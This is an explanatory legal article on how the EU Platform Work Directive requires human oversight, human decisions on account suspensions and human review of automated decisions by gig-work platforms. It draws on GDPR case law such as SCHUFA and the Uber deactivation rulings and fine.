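# Human Review of Automated Decisions under the EU Platform Work Directive, and Its Use as a Model for Hiring

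## What the directive regulates and whom it covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is a European Union law on the working conditions of people who get paid work through apps and websites. They include food couriers, ride-hail drivers, cleaners, carers and translators. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million in the EU. The directive covers whether these people are employees and how businesses use software to manage them, and it requires those businesses to put people in charge of certain decisions.

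A delivery platform's software might lock a courier out of her account after comparing her delivery times with those of other riders and flagging the difference as suspected fraud. She sees a template message and does not know which data the platform used, whether anybody looked at them or whom to ask. She earns nothing through the app until her account opens again.

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the company behind the Glovo delivery app there, for unlawfully processing the personal data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*. When Foodinho blocked or deactivated an account, it sent the courier a standard message that did not mention the right to contest the decision or ask for the account back. The authority began its inquiry after press reports that the account of Sebastian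 Galassi, a courier who had died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery, had been disconnected (Garante Privacy, 2024). It is harder to establish how often software wrongly locks people out. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. The survey is self-reported and American, but it suggests that wrongful lockouts are not isolated incidents.

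This use of software to do managers' work is called algorithmic management. In the directive's recitals (the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles), the European Parliament and Council listed the functions it takes over: allocating tasks, pricing individual assignments, setting schedules, giving instructions, evaluating work, rewarding and penalising. They added that people working under such systems often cannot find out how the algorithms work or reach a person to discuss a decision.

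The directive creates three human roles. The first is the overseer. Article 10, on human oversight, requires a platform to have enough staff to watch its systems and evaluate the effects of their decisions at least every two years. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The second is the decision-maker. Under the human decision rule in Article 10(5), only a human being may restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The third is provided by Article 11, on human review, which entitles the courier to a contact person who can discuss the reasons for a decision with her, and to a written reply if she asks the platform to review it. Neither article requires different people to fill these roles, so a platform could apparently give all three to the same employee, who would then review her own decision.

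### Platforms, people and systems

Whether any of this applies depends on the definitions in Article 2. A business is a digital labour platform only if its service meets four conditions:

- the business provides the service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as a website or an app;
- it does so at the request of a recipient of the service;
- organising paid work by individuals is a necessary and essential component, whether the work happens online or in a particular place;
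- the business uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems.

The third condition, that the service organises work, largely determines which services the directive covers. Under recital 20, organising work means at least playing a significant role in matching demand for a service with a person available to perform a specific task. A food delivery app does this, but a website that only lists local plumbers or advertises odd jobs does not. Article 2 also excludes services whose primary purpose is to exploit or share assets, such as short-term lets, and those through which non-professionals resell goods. Microwork sites are covered because they split a large job, such as tagging pictures, into small tasks and distribute them to a crowd.

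The fourth condition limits the directive to companies that use automated systems to manage work. A courier firm whose dispatchers assign every job by telephone, without such a system, is not a digital labour platform, regardless of how it treats its riders. A warehouse that uses software to rank its own pickers would normally fall outside the directive too, because no customer is asking it to organise an individual's work.

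Businesses cannot easily avoid the directive by relocating or outsourcing. It covers platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Member states must ensure that a courier who contracts with a subcontractor has the same level of protection as one who contracts directly with the platform. The platform also keeps its duties when an outside supplier runs the software.

The directive uses two terms for the people who do the work. A *person performing platform work* is any individual who does it, whatever the contract calls the relationship. A *platform worker* is a person performing platform work who has, or is legally deemed to have, an employment contract or employment relationship. National law, collective agreements and practice define what counts as one, with consideration to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The courier with the locked account is a person performing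 platform work. The facts of how she works determine whether she is also a platform worker, which affects some of her rights.

The directive covers two kinds of automated system. An automated monitoring system tracks, supervises or evaluates people's work by electronic means, or supports someone who does. An automated decision-making system is used by the platform to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect the people working through it. Article 2 lists recruitment first among its examples of these decisions, followed by access to assignments, earnings (including the price of a single job), safety and health, working time, training, promotion and contractual status, including the restriction, suspension or termination of an account.

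Because the definition includes the words "or support", it also covers software that only helps a person decide. Suppose a supervisor at the delivery company decides personally whom to suspend, but picks the names from a dashboard on which software has ranked riders by risk of fraud. The dashboard is an automated decision-making system because it supports the supervisor's decision. The definition sets no minimum for how much the software must contribute, and the main limit is that the decision must affect people significantly. A few of the directive's rules apply even without that limit. The ban on processing certain kinds of data, such as data on a person's emotional state or private conversations, extends to automated systems that take or support decisions affecting people "in any manner", and platforms must also disclose the categories of such decisions.

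### The older rule in the GDPR

EU law already regulated automated decisions through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), which has applied to companies and public bodies of every kind since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Data protection authorities read this as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

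There are three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down suitable safeguards. Even under these exceptions, a decision may be based on sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership, only with safeguards and only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

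Under the contract and consent exceptions, software can lock a courier's account first, and a person reviews the case when the courier asks. Article 12 of the same regulation (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law) gives the company one month to tell the courier what it has done about the request, and two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests.

The bigger gap is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose the platform's fraud software lists forty accounts every morning, and an employee looks at the names and scores on a screen and clicks to confirm each one, spending about fifteen seconds per account. The platform can argue that none of these decisions rested solely on automated processing. If that argument succeeds, Article 22 does not apply, so the platform needs no exception and owes none of the safeguards.

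In its guidelines on Article 22, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be meaningful. The Dutch authority quoted that guidance in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and observed that there was still no full definition of meaningful intervention. The employee who presses a button after fifteen seconds probably fails the test, but the courier sees only a locked account, so somebody has to investigate the company to find out how the decision was made. Cases with no human involvement are simpler. The Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports one such case, in which the Dutch authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers, a decision Uber has appealed.

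The directive makes much of this argument unnecessary. Article 11 applies even when a system only supports a decision, so the platform would owe all forty couriers an explanation and written reasons, whether the employee had studied their files or only clicked. For locked accounts, Article 10(5) also drops the exceptions for contracts, national legislation and consent, and requires a human decision. It does not define what a human must do to "take" a decision, so the question of whether a click is enough could arise again there. In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that people who depend on a platform often cannot refuse consent without harming their contractual relationship, and that platforms should therefore not rely on their consent to process personal data.

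The European Commission proposed changes to how Article 22 works in the Digital Omnibus, its plan to simplify EU digital law, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. A later draft compromise among national governments appeared to drop those changes, as the digital rights network EDRi noted with approval in its *Assessment of the first draft* in March 2026. This early draft is not final, but it shows that the proposed changes had met resistance.

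### Why the rules on software reach the self-employed

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the directive rests on two such powers in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 153 allows minimum rules on working conditions, and Article 16 allows rules on the protection of personal data. In recital 16, the European Parliament and Council called the two aims "inseparably linked" and said that neither was secondary.

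The distinction between labour law and data protection law determines who gets which rights. Working-conditions law of this kind covers only people in an employment relationship. Data protection law covers any individual whose data a company processes, and software that ranks couriers processes the same data about self-employed and employed riders. The legislators also argued in recital 54 that these systems have a similar impact on both groups' personal data and earning opportunities. They therefore applied the rules they could frame as data protection to everyone doing platform work, and limited the rules that belong purely to labour law to platform workers, who have an employment relationship.

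| Rule in the directive | Platform workers | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data, information about the systems (Articles 7 and 9) | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight and evaluation (Article 10(1) to (4)) | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision rule (Article 10(5)) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, contact person, written reasons, review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, except "business users" |
| Safety and health (Article 12) | Yes | No |
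| Information and consultation about new systems (Articles 13 and 14) | Yes | No |

If the legislators had relied only on the first power, a platform could have avoided the human decision rule by keeping its couriers self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli report the Commission's estimate that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as an independent contractor. Those workers would have had to win a case about their status before they could demand that a human review their account, and genuinely self-employed people could never have demanded it.

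The directive still protects some people less than others. Representatives of the self-employed have only some of the rights that it gives to workers' representatives, and can use them only to protect the personal data of the people they represent. The exception for business users may matter more. The term comes from a 2019 regulation on fairness for businesses that trade through online platforms, and broadly means someone who offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in a commercial or professional capacity. A self-employed cleaner who finds private households through an app seems to be one. A courier is a harder case, since the platform may be selling the delivery as its own service. Article 11 does not apply to business users, and the 2019 regulation governs the review of decisions instead. Article 10 still applies, so a human must decide whether to suspend the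 cleaner's account, but the cleaner cannot use the directive to demand a contact person or a reply within two weeks.

The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would repeal the 2019 regulation. The scope of the exception could then depend on any transitional rule that comes with the repeal.

### From proposal to deadline

The Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, and it took almost three years to pass. Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached a first agreement in December 2023, but twelve countries opposed it shortly before Christmas. A softer version followed in February 2024. On 16 February, France refused to support it and Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained (De La Feld, 2024, *Who blocked the EU directive on the rights of riders*). An abstention counts as a vote against in this procedure, so the four countries together could block the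 text.

The dispute was mainly about the directive's presumption of employment. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The 2023 text would have triggered the presumption when two of five listed indicators were present. The final text leaves the test of direction and control to national law, collective agreements and practice, taking into account the case law of the Court of Justice.

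With that change, the directive eventually passed. In the governments' vote on 14 October 2024, none opposed it and only Germany abstained, according to Philipp Dunkel in Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). The directive is formally dated 23 October and entered into force on 1 December 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms* (2024).

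The directive gave the courier no protection she could use as soon as it entered into force. A regulation such as the GDPR applies directly, but a directive requires member states to write their own rules, a step known as transposition. The deadline was 2 December 2026. That day, the Commission urged governments to complete transposition "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). All but four had missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. In a country that has yet to legislate, a courier with a locked account still has to rely largely on the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed, and on existing national labour law.

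## Staff who oversee automated systems and the two-yearly evaluation

A courier whose account is locked can complain about her own case, but she cannot tell whether the software locks out people like her more often than others. Only the platform has the data to check this, and Article 10 of the EU Platform Work Directive requires it to do so even if nobody complains.

The platform must oversee individual decisions that an automated system has taken or supported. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how these decisions affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation, though the directive gives them no role in daily oversight. If the oversight or the evaluation identifies a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take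 the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in the future. That can mean changing the system or no longer using it. The platform must also send information on the evaluation to the workers' representatives and, on request, to national authorities and the people who work through it.

The Commission's original proposal did not explicitly mention the risk of discrimination. Potocka-Sionek (2024), in *Gestión de algoritmos. El caso del trabajo en plataformas*, called its later addition an important advance and gave pay as an example of the risk. Platforms can use data about location, behaviour and demand to pay each worker differently, a practice that the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. A courier who sees only her own earnings would struggle to detect it.

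*The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the Commission's expert group on transposition read the article to mean that staff monitor the system and intervene where necessary. The group called this "human-on-the-loop", as opposed to "human-in-the-loop", where a person controls each decision. For the evaluation, the group suggested examining a representative sample of decisions.

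Sampling decisions for review is sensible, but a random sample can miss rare kinds of decision. Suppose a platform's systems make a million decisions a month, nearly all of them about which courier to offer an order, and 200 of them restrict an account. A random sample of 5,000 decisions would contain one restriction on average. To learn much about restrictions, staff would have to sample them separately or read all 200.

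### What the staff need

A platform could comply with all this on paper by giving one junior employee the title of overseer. Article 10(2) tries to prevent that.

A platform needs enough staff for "effective" oversight and evaluation. If 3,000 decisions a day significantly affect couriers and checking one properly takes ten minutes, an employee working eight hours can check 48, or 1.6%. Checking a tenth would take seven people. The directive does not say what share would be enough.

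The staff must also have the necessary competence and training, though the directive does not prescribe any qualification or course. An employee who does not know what a fraud score measures has little basis for disagreeing with it, and one who has never compared outcomes between groups may miss discrimination that isn't visible in any single file. Researchers have tested in experiments whether training stops people from following a wrong recommendation.

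The directive requires overseers to have authority, including the power to override automated decisions, because competence is of little use to a support agent who can see a software mistake but can only forward a ticket. However, the platform as a company has the duty to change or stop a system. An overseer can reopen a courier's account, but may still need a manager's approval to remove the rule that locked it.

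Overriding the software can also cost the platform money or embarrass the team that built it. Article 10(2) protects overseers from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment when they exercise their functions. It does not specify who must prove why an overseer lost her job. Article 23 can shift the burden of proof to the platform, but only when a person performing platform work says she lost her contract for using her rights under the directive. An overseer in the head office does not normally perform platform work, so her protection will depend on how national law implements Article 10(2).

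The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also requires human overseers with competence, training and authority. The law firm Ogletree considers the directive stricter because it also requires an evaluation every two years and requires the results to be shared.

### Checks before a system starts or changes

The evaluation looks back at decisions that have already affected people. Two other procedures can identify problems earlier.

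A data-protection impact assessment is a process for identifying and reducing the risks of handling personal data as early as possible. The GDPR requires one when the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 8 of the directive treats any processing of personal data by a platform's automated monitoring or decision-making systems as likely to create such a risk, so a platform cannot skip the assessment by deciding that its software is harmless. According to Wray, the platform must carry out the assessment before it starts processing data, or when the new law takes effect if the system is already running, and repeat it when the risk changes.

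The platform must seek the views of the people who work through it and of their representatives, and give the finished assessment to the workers' representatives. Under the GDPR, as Wray notes, a company has more choice about whom to consult and does not have to share the result. Potocka-Sionek welcomed the role for representatives but pointed out that the provision gives no details of the procedure. A platform could send couriers a short online form and claim that it had sought their views. Still, *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Work Directive*, an article in the *International Journal of Comparative Labour Law and Industrial Relations*, concludes that the directive generally improves on the GDPR for workers. It compares the two laws on four topics, including impact assessments, and finds the remaining problems mostly in transparency and the legal grounds for processing data.

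Consultation under Article 13 covers more than personal data. The platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change how it uses one. Under recital 52, this should happen before the platform takes the decision, and the representatives should get the information in time to prepare. Consultation is an exchange of views, so the representatives have no veto.

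Because these systems are technically complex, the representatives may choose an expert to help them when they need one to examine the matter and form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the member state, it pays the expert's expenses, provided that they are proportionate. Representatives at a smaller platform may still use an expert, but the directive does not require the platform to pay. Member states may decide how often representatives can request an expert, as long as the assistance remains effective.

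The threshold could exempt some very large platforms. Article 13 counts "workers", which probably leaves out the self-employed. On that reading, a platform with 5,000 self-employed couriers and 200 employees would not have to pay for an expert. The right to an expert also applies only to consultation, not to the two-yearly evaluation, where somebody who can question the platform's statistics may be just as useful. Wray recommends that national laws extend the right to all the rules on algorithmic management.

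### An evaluation that finds a gap

Suppose a delivery platform has 800 female and 3,200 male couriers, and over two years it restricts the accounts of 96 women (12%) and 192 men (6%). With numbers this large, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. On a platform with 40 women and 160 men, restricting the accounts of five women and ten men would produce a similar gap, which could easily be due to chance.

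The staff then have to find out why the rates differ. *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes two possible causes. Customers' ratings can reflect their stereotypes, and criteria such as availability or response time can put some groups at a disadvantage because of existing inequalities. For example, the staff might find that the software flags couriers for restriction when they decline many orders between six and nine in the evening, and that women with young children decline more of them. Even if an employee confirmed every restriction, as the human decision rule requires, the restrictions still belong in the evaluation because the software supported those decisions.

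A twofold gap does not prove discrimination, because EU equality law can allow a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The platform might argue that it needs reliable couriers at dinner time. But under Article 10(3) a high *risk* of discrimination is enough to trigger the duty to act, so the platform cannot wait for a court to settle the argument. The directive does not define "high", and the platform itself assesses the risk. The risk here would be hard to call low, because the gap is large, the staff have traced it to one criterion, and the platform could have offered these couriers fewer evening orders without restricting their accounts. The platform must also act if even one restriction infringed a courier's rights, however small the risk of discrimination.

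The platform might now drop the evening criterion, give it less weight or stop using the system to flag accounts. It has to change or stop using the system only "if appropriate", but the steps it takes must be enough to avoid such decisions in the future. An email reminding employees to be careful would probably not be enough if the software kept producing the same list.

The remedy can trigger the other procedures. Under Article 9, the platform must inform couriers and workers' representatives before it introduces a change that affects working conditions. If the change is substantial, the platform must also consult the representatives, who may bring in their expert. If the change alters the risks to personal data, the platform must revisit its impact assessment.

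None of this automatically reopens the 96 accounts, because Article 10(3) is about future decisions. The women would have to use the review and correction rights in Article 11, or seek redress under Article 18. They can ask for information on the evaluation, which could help them show that their cases were part of a pattern.

The same test would be much harder for ethnic origin. A platform may well have recorded its couriers' sex, but Article 7 bars it from using its automated systems to infer racial or ethnic origin, disability, religion and several other characteristics. Using software to guess couriers' backgrounds from their names would be legally risky at best. The platform could run an anonymous, voluntary survey about both origin and past restrictions, but couriers who have lost their accounts may not reply. An evaluation could therefore look thorough and still miss some of the discrimination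 that the ban on inference aims to prevent.

### Where the process could fail

The example assumes that the staff noticed the gap. Since the directive sets no staffing ratio, a platform can claim that one analyst is enough, and somebody else would have to show otherwise. The best reply is that Article 10(2) requires enough people for *effective* oversight, and a team that missed an obvious twofold gap for two years was probably too small or poorly trained. That argument works mainly in hindsight. Article 28 lets member states adopt more specific rules under Article 10, by law or through collective agreements. But a fixed number of staff per courier would be crude, since a platform that automates few decisions needs less oversight than one that automates nearly all of them. In recital 70, the EU's legislators also asked governments to avoid unnecessary burdens on small businesses.

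Self-evaluation is a more serious weakness. The platform designs the evaluation, judges whether a risk is high and chooses the remedy, even though an unwelcome finding may cost it money. Potocka-Sionek criticised the lack of external auditors to check whether the remedy is adequate, and wrote that national authorities can only request information on the outcome. She also regretted that a proposal in a European Parliament report was dropped. Under that proposal, authorities would have taken coordinated measures if an impact assessment found that a platform was not complying with workers' rights.

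Her description fits Article 10 on its own, but Article 24 gives authorities more power than she suggests. It makes the GDPR's supervisory authorities responsible for enforcing Articles 7 to 11 on data-protection matters, with the GDPR's procedures and maximum fines. They can investigate a platform and order it to change how it processes data, so a platform that ignores the findings of its own evaluation takes a legal risk. But an authority would first need a reason to investigate, and the platform does not have to send the evaluation unless the authority asks for it.

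The platform does not have to publish the evaluation. Researchers, journalists and people considering joining the platform have no right to it under Article 10. A courier can ask for it, but she has to know that it exists, and the directive entitles her only to "information on the evaluation", so a platform could argue that a short summary is enough.

Two years is a long time between evaluations of software that may change every week. Potocka-Sionek doubted that the interval was sufficient and would have preferred an evaluation whenever a platform introduces a new system. Averaging over a long interval can also hide problems. If the software restricted women three times as often as men for six months, and equally often for the next eighteen, the ratio for the whole period would be only 1.5 (assuming that the number of couriers and the men's rate stayed constant). If the same disparity began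 two months before the evaluation, the ratio would be about 1.2.

The Directive requires platforms to evaluate their automated systems regularly, at least every two years, and to oversee them in the meantime. A platform that discovers discrimination through this oversight has the same duty to act as if an evaluation had found it, so it cannot wait for the next evaluation. Substantial changes to the systems also require consultation. However, a series of small updates could still cause a problem that lasts until the next evaluation if none of them counts as substantial and nobody monitors their combined effect.

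The directive does not say when the first evaluation is due. If the two years run from the transposition deadline, platforms could wait until December 2028, and late national laws may delay it further. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, so it may have only one round of evaluations to study.

The evaluation can also miss applicants whom the software rejected. Article 7's limits on data protect applicants, but the Article 10 evaluation covers the impact on persons performing platform work. Potocka-Sionek regretted that it does not extend to people going through recruitment, since discrimination often occurs at the selection stage. A platform could therefore evaluate how it treats its couriers without checking whether its software rejects one group of applicants more often than others.

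The evaluation depends heavily on workers' representatives, and many platforms may have none. Couriers have no common workplace where they could get to know each other and organise. Those who do organise may still have fewer rights if they are self-employed. The Commission estimated in 2021 that about 90% of people working through platforms were formally self-employed, although the presumption of employment may change the status of some of them. Who can take part depends on the procedure:

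| Procedure | Workers' representatives | Representatives of the self-employed | No representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 8) | Give views and receive the assessment | Give views and receive the assessment, to protect personal data | Platform asks the people who work through it |
| Two-yearly evaluation (Article 10(1)) | Take part | No right to take part | Platform evaluates alone |
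| Information on the evaluation (Article 10(4)) | Receive it automatically | Receive it automatically, to protect personal data | Individuals have to ask |
| Consultation on new systems and substantial changes (Article 13) | Yes, with an expert if needed | No | Written information for platform workers only (Article 14) |

Wray states that the duty to share the evaluation does not cover representatives of the self-employed, but Article 15 expressly lists Article 10(4), which contains that duty, among their rights. National law and practice determine whether self-employed people have recognised representatives.

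If there are no workers' representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform platform workers in writing about new systems and substantial changes, but nobody has to consult them. The directive does not provide a substitute for representatives in the evaluation, so a platform whose workers have none can carry it out without anyone from outside management taking part. To make organising easier, Article 20 requires platforms to give the people who work through them a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and Article 25 requires member states to promote collective bargaining.

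## Suspensions and terminations that a human must decide

The two-yearly evaluation checks for patterns across many decisions, often long after couriers have lost work because of them. Article 10(5) applies to individual accounts, at the moment a courier loses access. Under this human decision rule, a human must take any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" the account or contractual relationship of a person performing platform work, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule is a single sentence that contains no exceptions and does not define its terms.

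### Which decisions need a human

Terminating a courier's account ends her access permanently, while suspending it ends her access temporarily. The rule sets no minimum length for a suspension, so even a one-hour suspension needs a human decision.

"Restrict" is the broadest of the terms. A courier with a restricted account can still work but may be unable to accept cash orders or book Friday evening shifts. Article 22 of the GDPR would protect her only if the restriction had a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and the platform could argue that losing a few cash orders did not meet that test. Article 10(5) has no such threshold for restrictions.

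The rule also covers both the account and the contractual relationship, so a platform cannot avoid it by shutting a courier out of the app while leaving her contract in force.

The meaning of "equivalent detriment" is less clear. Articles 9 and 11 both mention refusals to pay for completed work, but Article 10(5) does not, so a platform could infer that the legislators left them out on purpose. However, a courier who loses a week's earnings of €600 is worse off than one who loses access for an afternoon, so refusing a large payment probably counts as equivalent detriment, while a dispute over €4 for a single delivery probably does not. The listed measures also include restrictions, the mildest of them, which suggests that the detriment need not be as serious as dismissal.

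The rule requires a human to decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, but software may lift a restriction or reopen an account without anyone's approval. The rule protects only people who already perform platform work, so it does not help an applicant whom software rejects before she has an account.

Some suspensions leave a human with very little to decide. Suppose a driver's insurance certificate expires at midnight, and software blocks him from taking passengers until he uploads a new one. The block is a suspension, and the Directive has no exception for simple facts, although the platform might argue that the law barred him from driving and that it decided nothing itself. Software can also misread a certificate. The platform can comply easily because it knows the expiry date. An employee can check the file the day before and decide to suspend the account from midnight,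 since Article 10(5) requires a human to take the decision but doesn't require her to be working when it takes effect.

### How much the human has to do

Overseers and contact persons must have competence, training and authority, but Article 10(5) requires only that "a human being" decide on suspensions and terminations. Read literally, it would allow an untrained temporary worker at a contractor in another country to make these decisions.

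The rest of the directive supports a stricter reading. Its rules on oversight and review repeatedly refer to decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems, so the legislators distinguished between taking a decision and supporting one. Article 10(5) requires a human to take the decision and lets software only support it. If an employee approves every name on the fraud system's list without looking into any of them, the software has done more than support her decisions.

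National laws implementing this sentence are new or still missing, so the best guidance comes from court rulings on the GDPR. The most important is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions about contracts.

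The Court rejected that argument, which would have left a large gap in Article 22. OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to disclose the information it held, and the lender generally would not have had that information. The Court instead read the word "decision" in the article broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. On those facts, the Court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

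The judgment applies to a platform that buys fraud scores from an outside supplier and locks nearly every account with a bad one. It applies less clearly when a platform runs its own software, because the same company then produces the score and makes the decision, and the courier knows whom to ask. But the Court also objected to treating a score as a mere "preparatory act" when it largely settles the outcome, and that objection applies to a platform's own software too. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but "almost all cases" was enough, and a lower share might be too.

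A courier could use this reasoning under the directive to argue that the fraud score was the real decision to suspend her, and that a machine made it. The platform would answer that the Court was interpreting a different law and that the directive explicitly allows software to support decisions. The courier's argument looks stronger if the platform's records show that its staff rarely depart from the score.

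The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the work of the humans involved in such decisions eight months before SCHUFA. Four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports that nobody from Uber spoke to them or heard their side. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions.

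The drivers had a right to that information only if the decisions were solely automated, because the court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision covers no others. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, called this narrow reading understandable but preferred a broader Austrian one, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes. On the court's reading, the drivers could win only if the part Uber's employees played in the decisions did not count as human involvement.

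Uber described a procedure in which software signalled possible fraud, a specialised team investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated the account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this procedure as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

The appeal court wanted evidence. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but in the court's view it did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. It therefore rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop", as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection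 rights* also reports. (The closing paragraph of WageIndicator's summary attributes the opposite finding to the appeal court. It seems to repeat the 2021 ruling by mistake.)

Uber's two-person check satisfied one court but failed in the next because Uber could not document it. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. The directive has no equivalent requirement for Article 10(5), but Article 21 requires member states to let courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. A platform that never records what its employees read before they suspend someone will have little evidence to disclose.

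It is less clear what a person would have to do for the decision to count as human. The European data protection authorities' guidelines, as Metikoš summarises them, require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court also looked for contact with the driver. Article 10(5) does not mention a hearing, and an employee could reach a careful decision from delivery records alone. But an employee who never asks the courier will often miss an explanation that the records cannot show, such as a closed road that caused a suspicious detour.

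### The 2026 fine on Uber

The largest case on automatic deactivation raised a simpler question, because the regulator found that no human had taken part. It began when 171 French Uber drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which filed a collective complaint for them in 2020 with CNIL, the French data protection authority. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint grew in 2021 and covered several issues, including poor information for drivers and transfers of their data outside the EU.

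Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation and CNIL cooperated. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 over the information and €290 million in July 2024 over the transfers, then turned to the automated decisions. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the decision was dated 17 August 2026 and that the authority confirmed it four days later. The fine is €824,990,000. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion.

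Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts when they found signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. Low customer ratings also led to automatic suspension and, if the ratings stayed low, to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, in CNIL's words. It held that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers as much about the automated decisions as Article 13 requires. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

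Uber has appealed the decision. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a human reviewed a case before any permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

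That number is small, but it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and it excludes all drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The authority set the fine as a share of Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, less than half the 4% maximum.

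The appeal could settle whether a short suspension is serious enough for Article 22, a question the two sides seem to see very differently. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, stressed that drivers had no income "from one moment to the next". If the judges agree with the authority, software that locks an account for a single night may need one of the article's exceptions. If they side with Uber, the GDPR may not cover brief locks at all. There is no final ruling yet, and large GDPR fines are often overturned or reduced. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was still under challenge.

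The Dutch authority applied the GDPR, not the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted two years after the conduct ended. The decision does not interpret Article 10(5). It also gives little guidance on how much a human must do, because the authority found no human whose work it could assess.

### An account locked at 02:00

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier at 02:00 for probably faking several deliveries and locks her account. By the time an employee opens the file at 09:00, the courier has been unable to work for seven hours.

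Under the GDPR, the lock at 02:00 was based solely on automated processing because nobody reviewed it. If seven hours without access significantly affects the courier, as the Dutch authority's reasoning suggests, the lock is unlawful unless an exception applies. The contract exception requires the automated decision itself to be necessary. The platform would probably argue that it needs fraud controls to perform its contracts, but a night-shift employee could have checked the file within minutes.

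The platform might also look for a law that authorises the lock. Recital 71 of the GDPR names fraud monitoring and the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which EU or national law may allow automated decisions. The platform would need such a law, because a clause in its own terms would not be enough. If an exception applies, the platform may lock the account and check afterwards.

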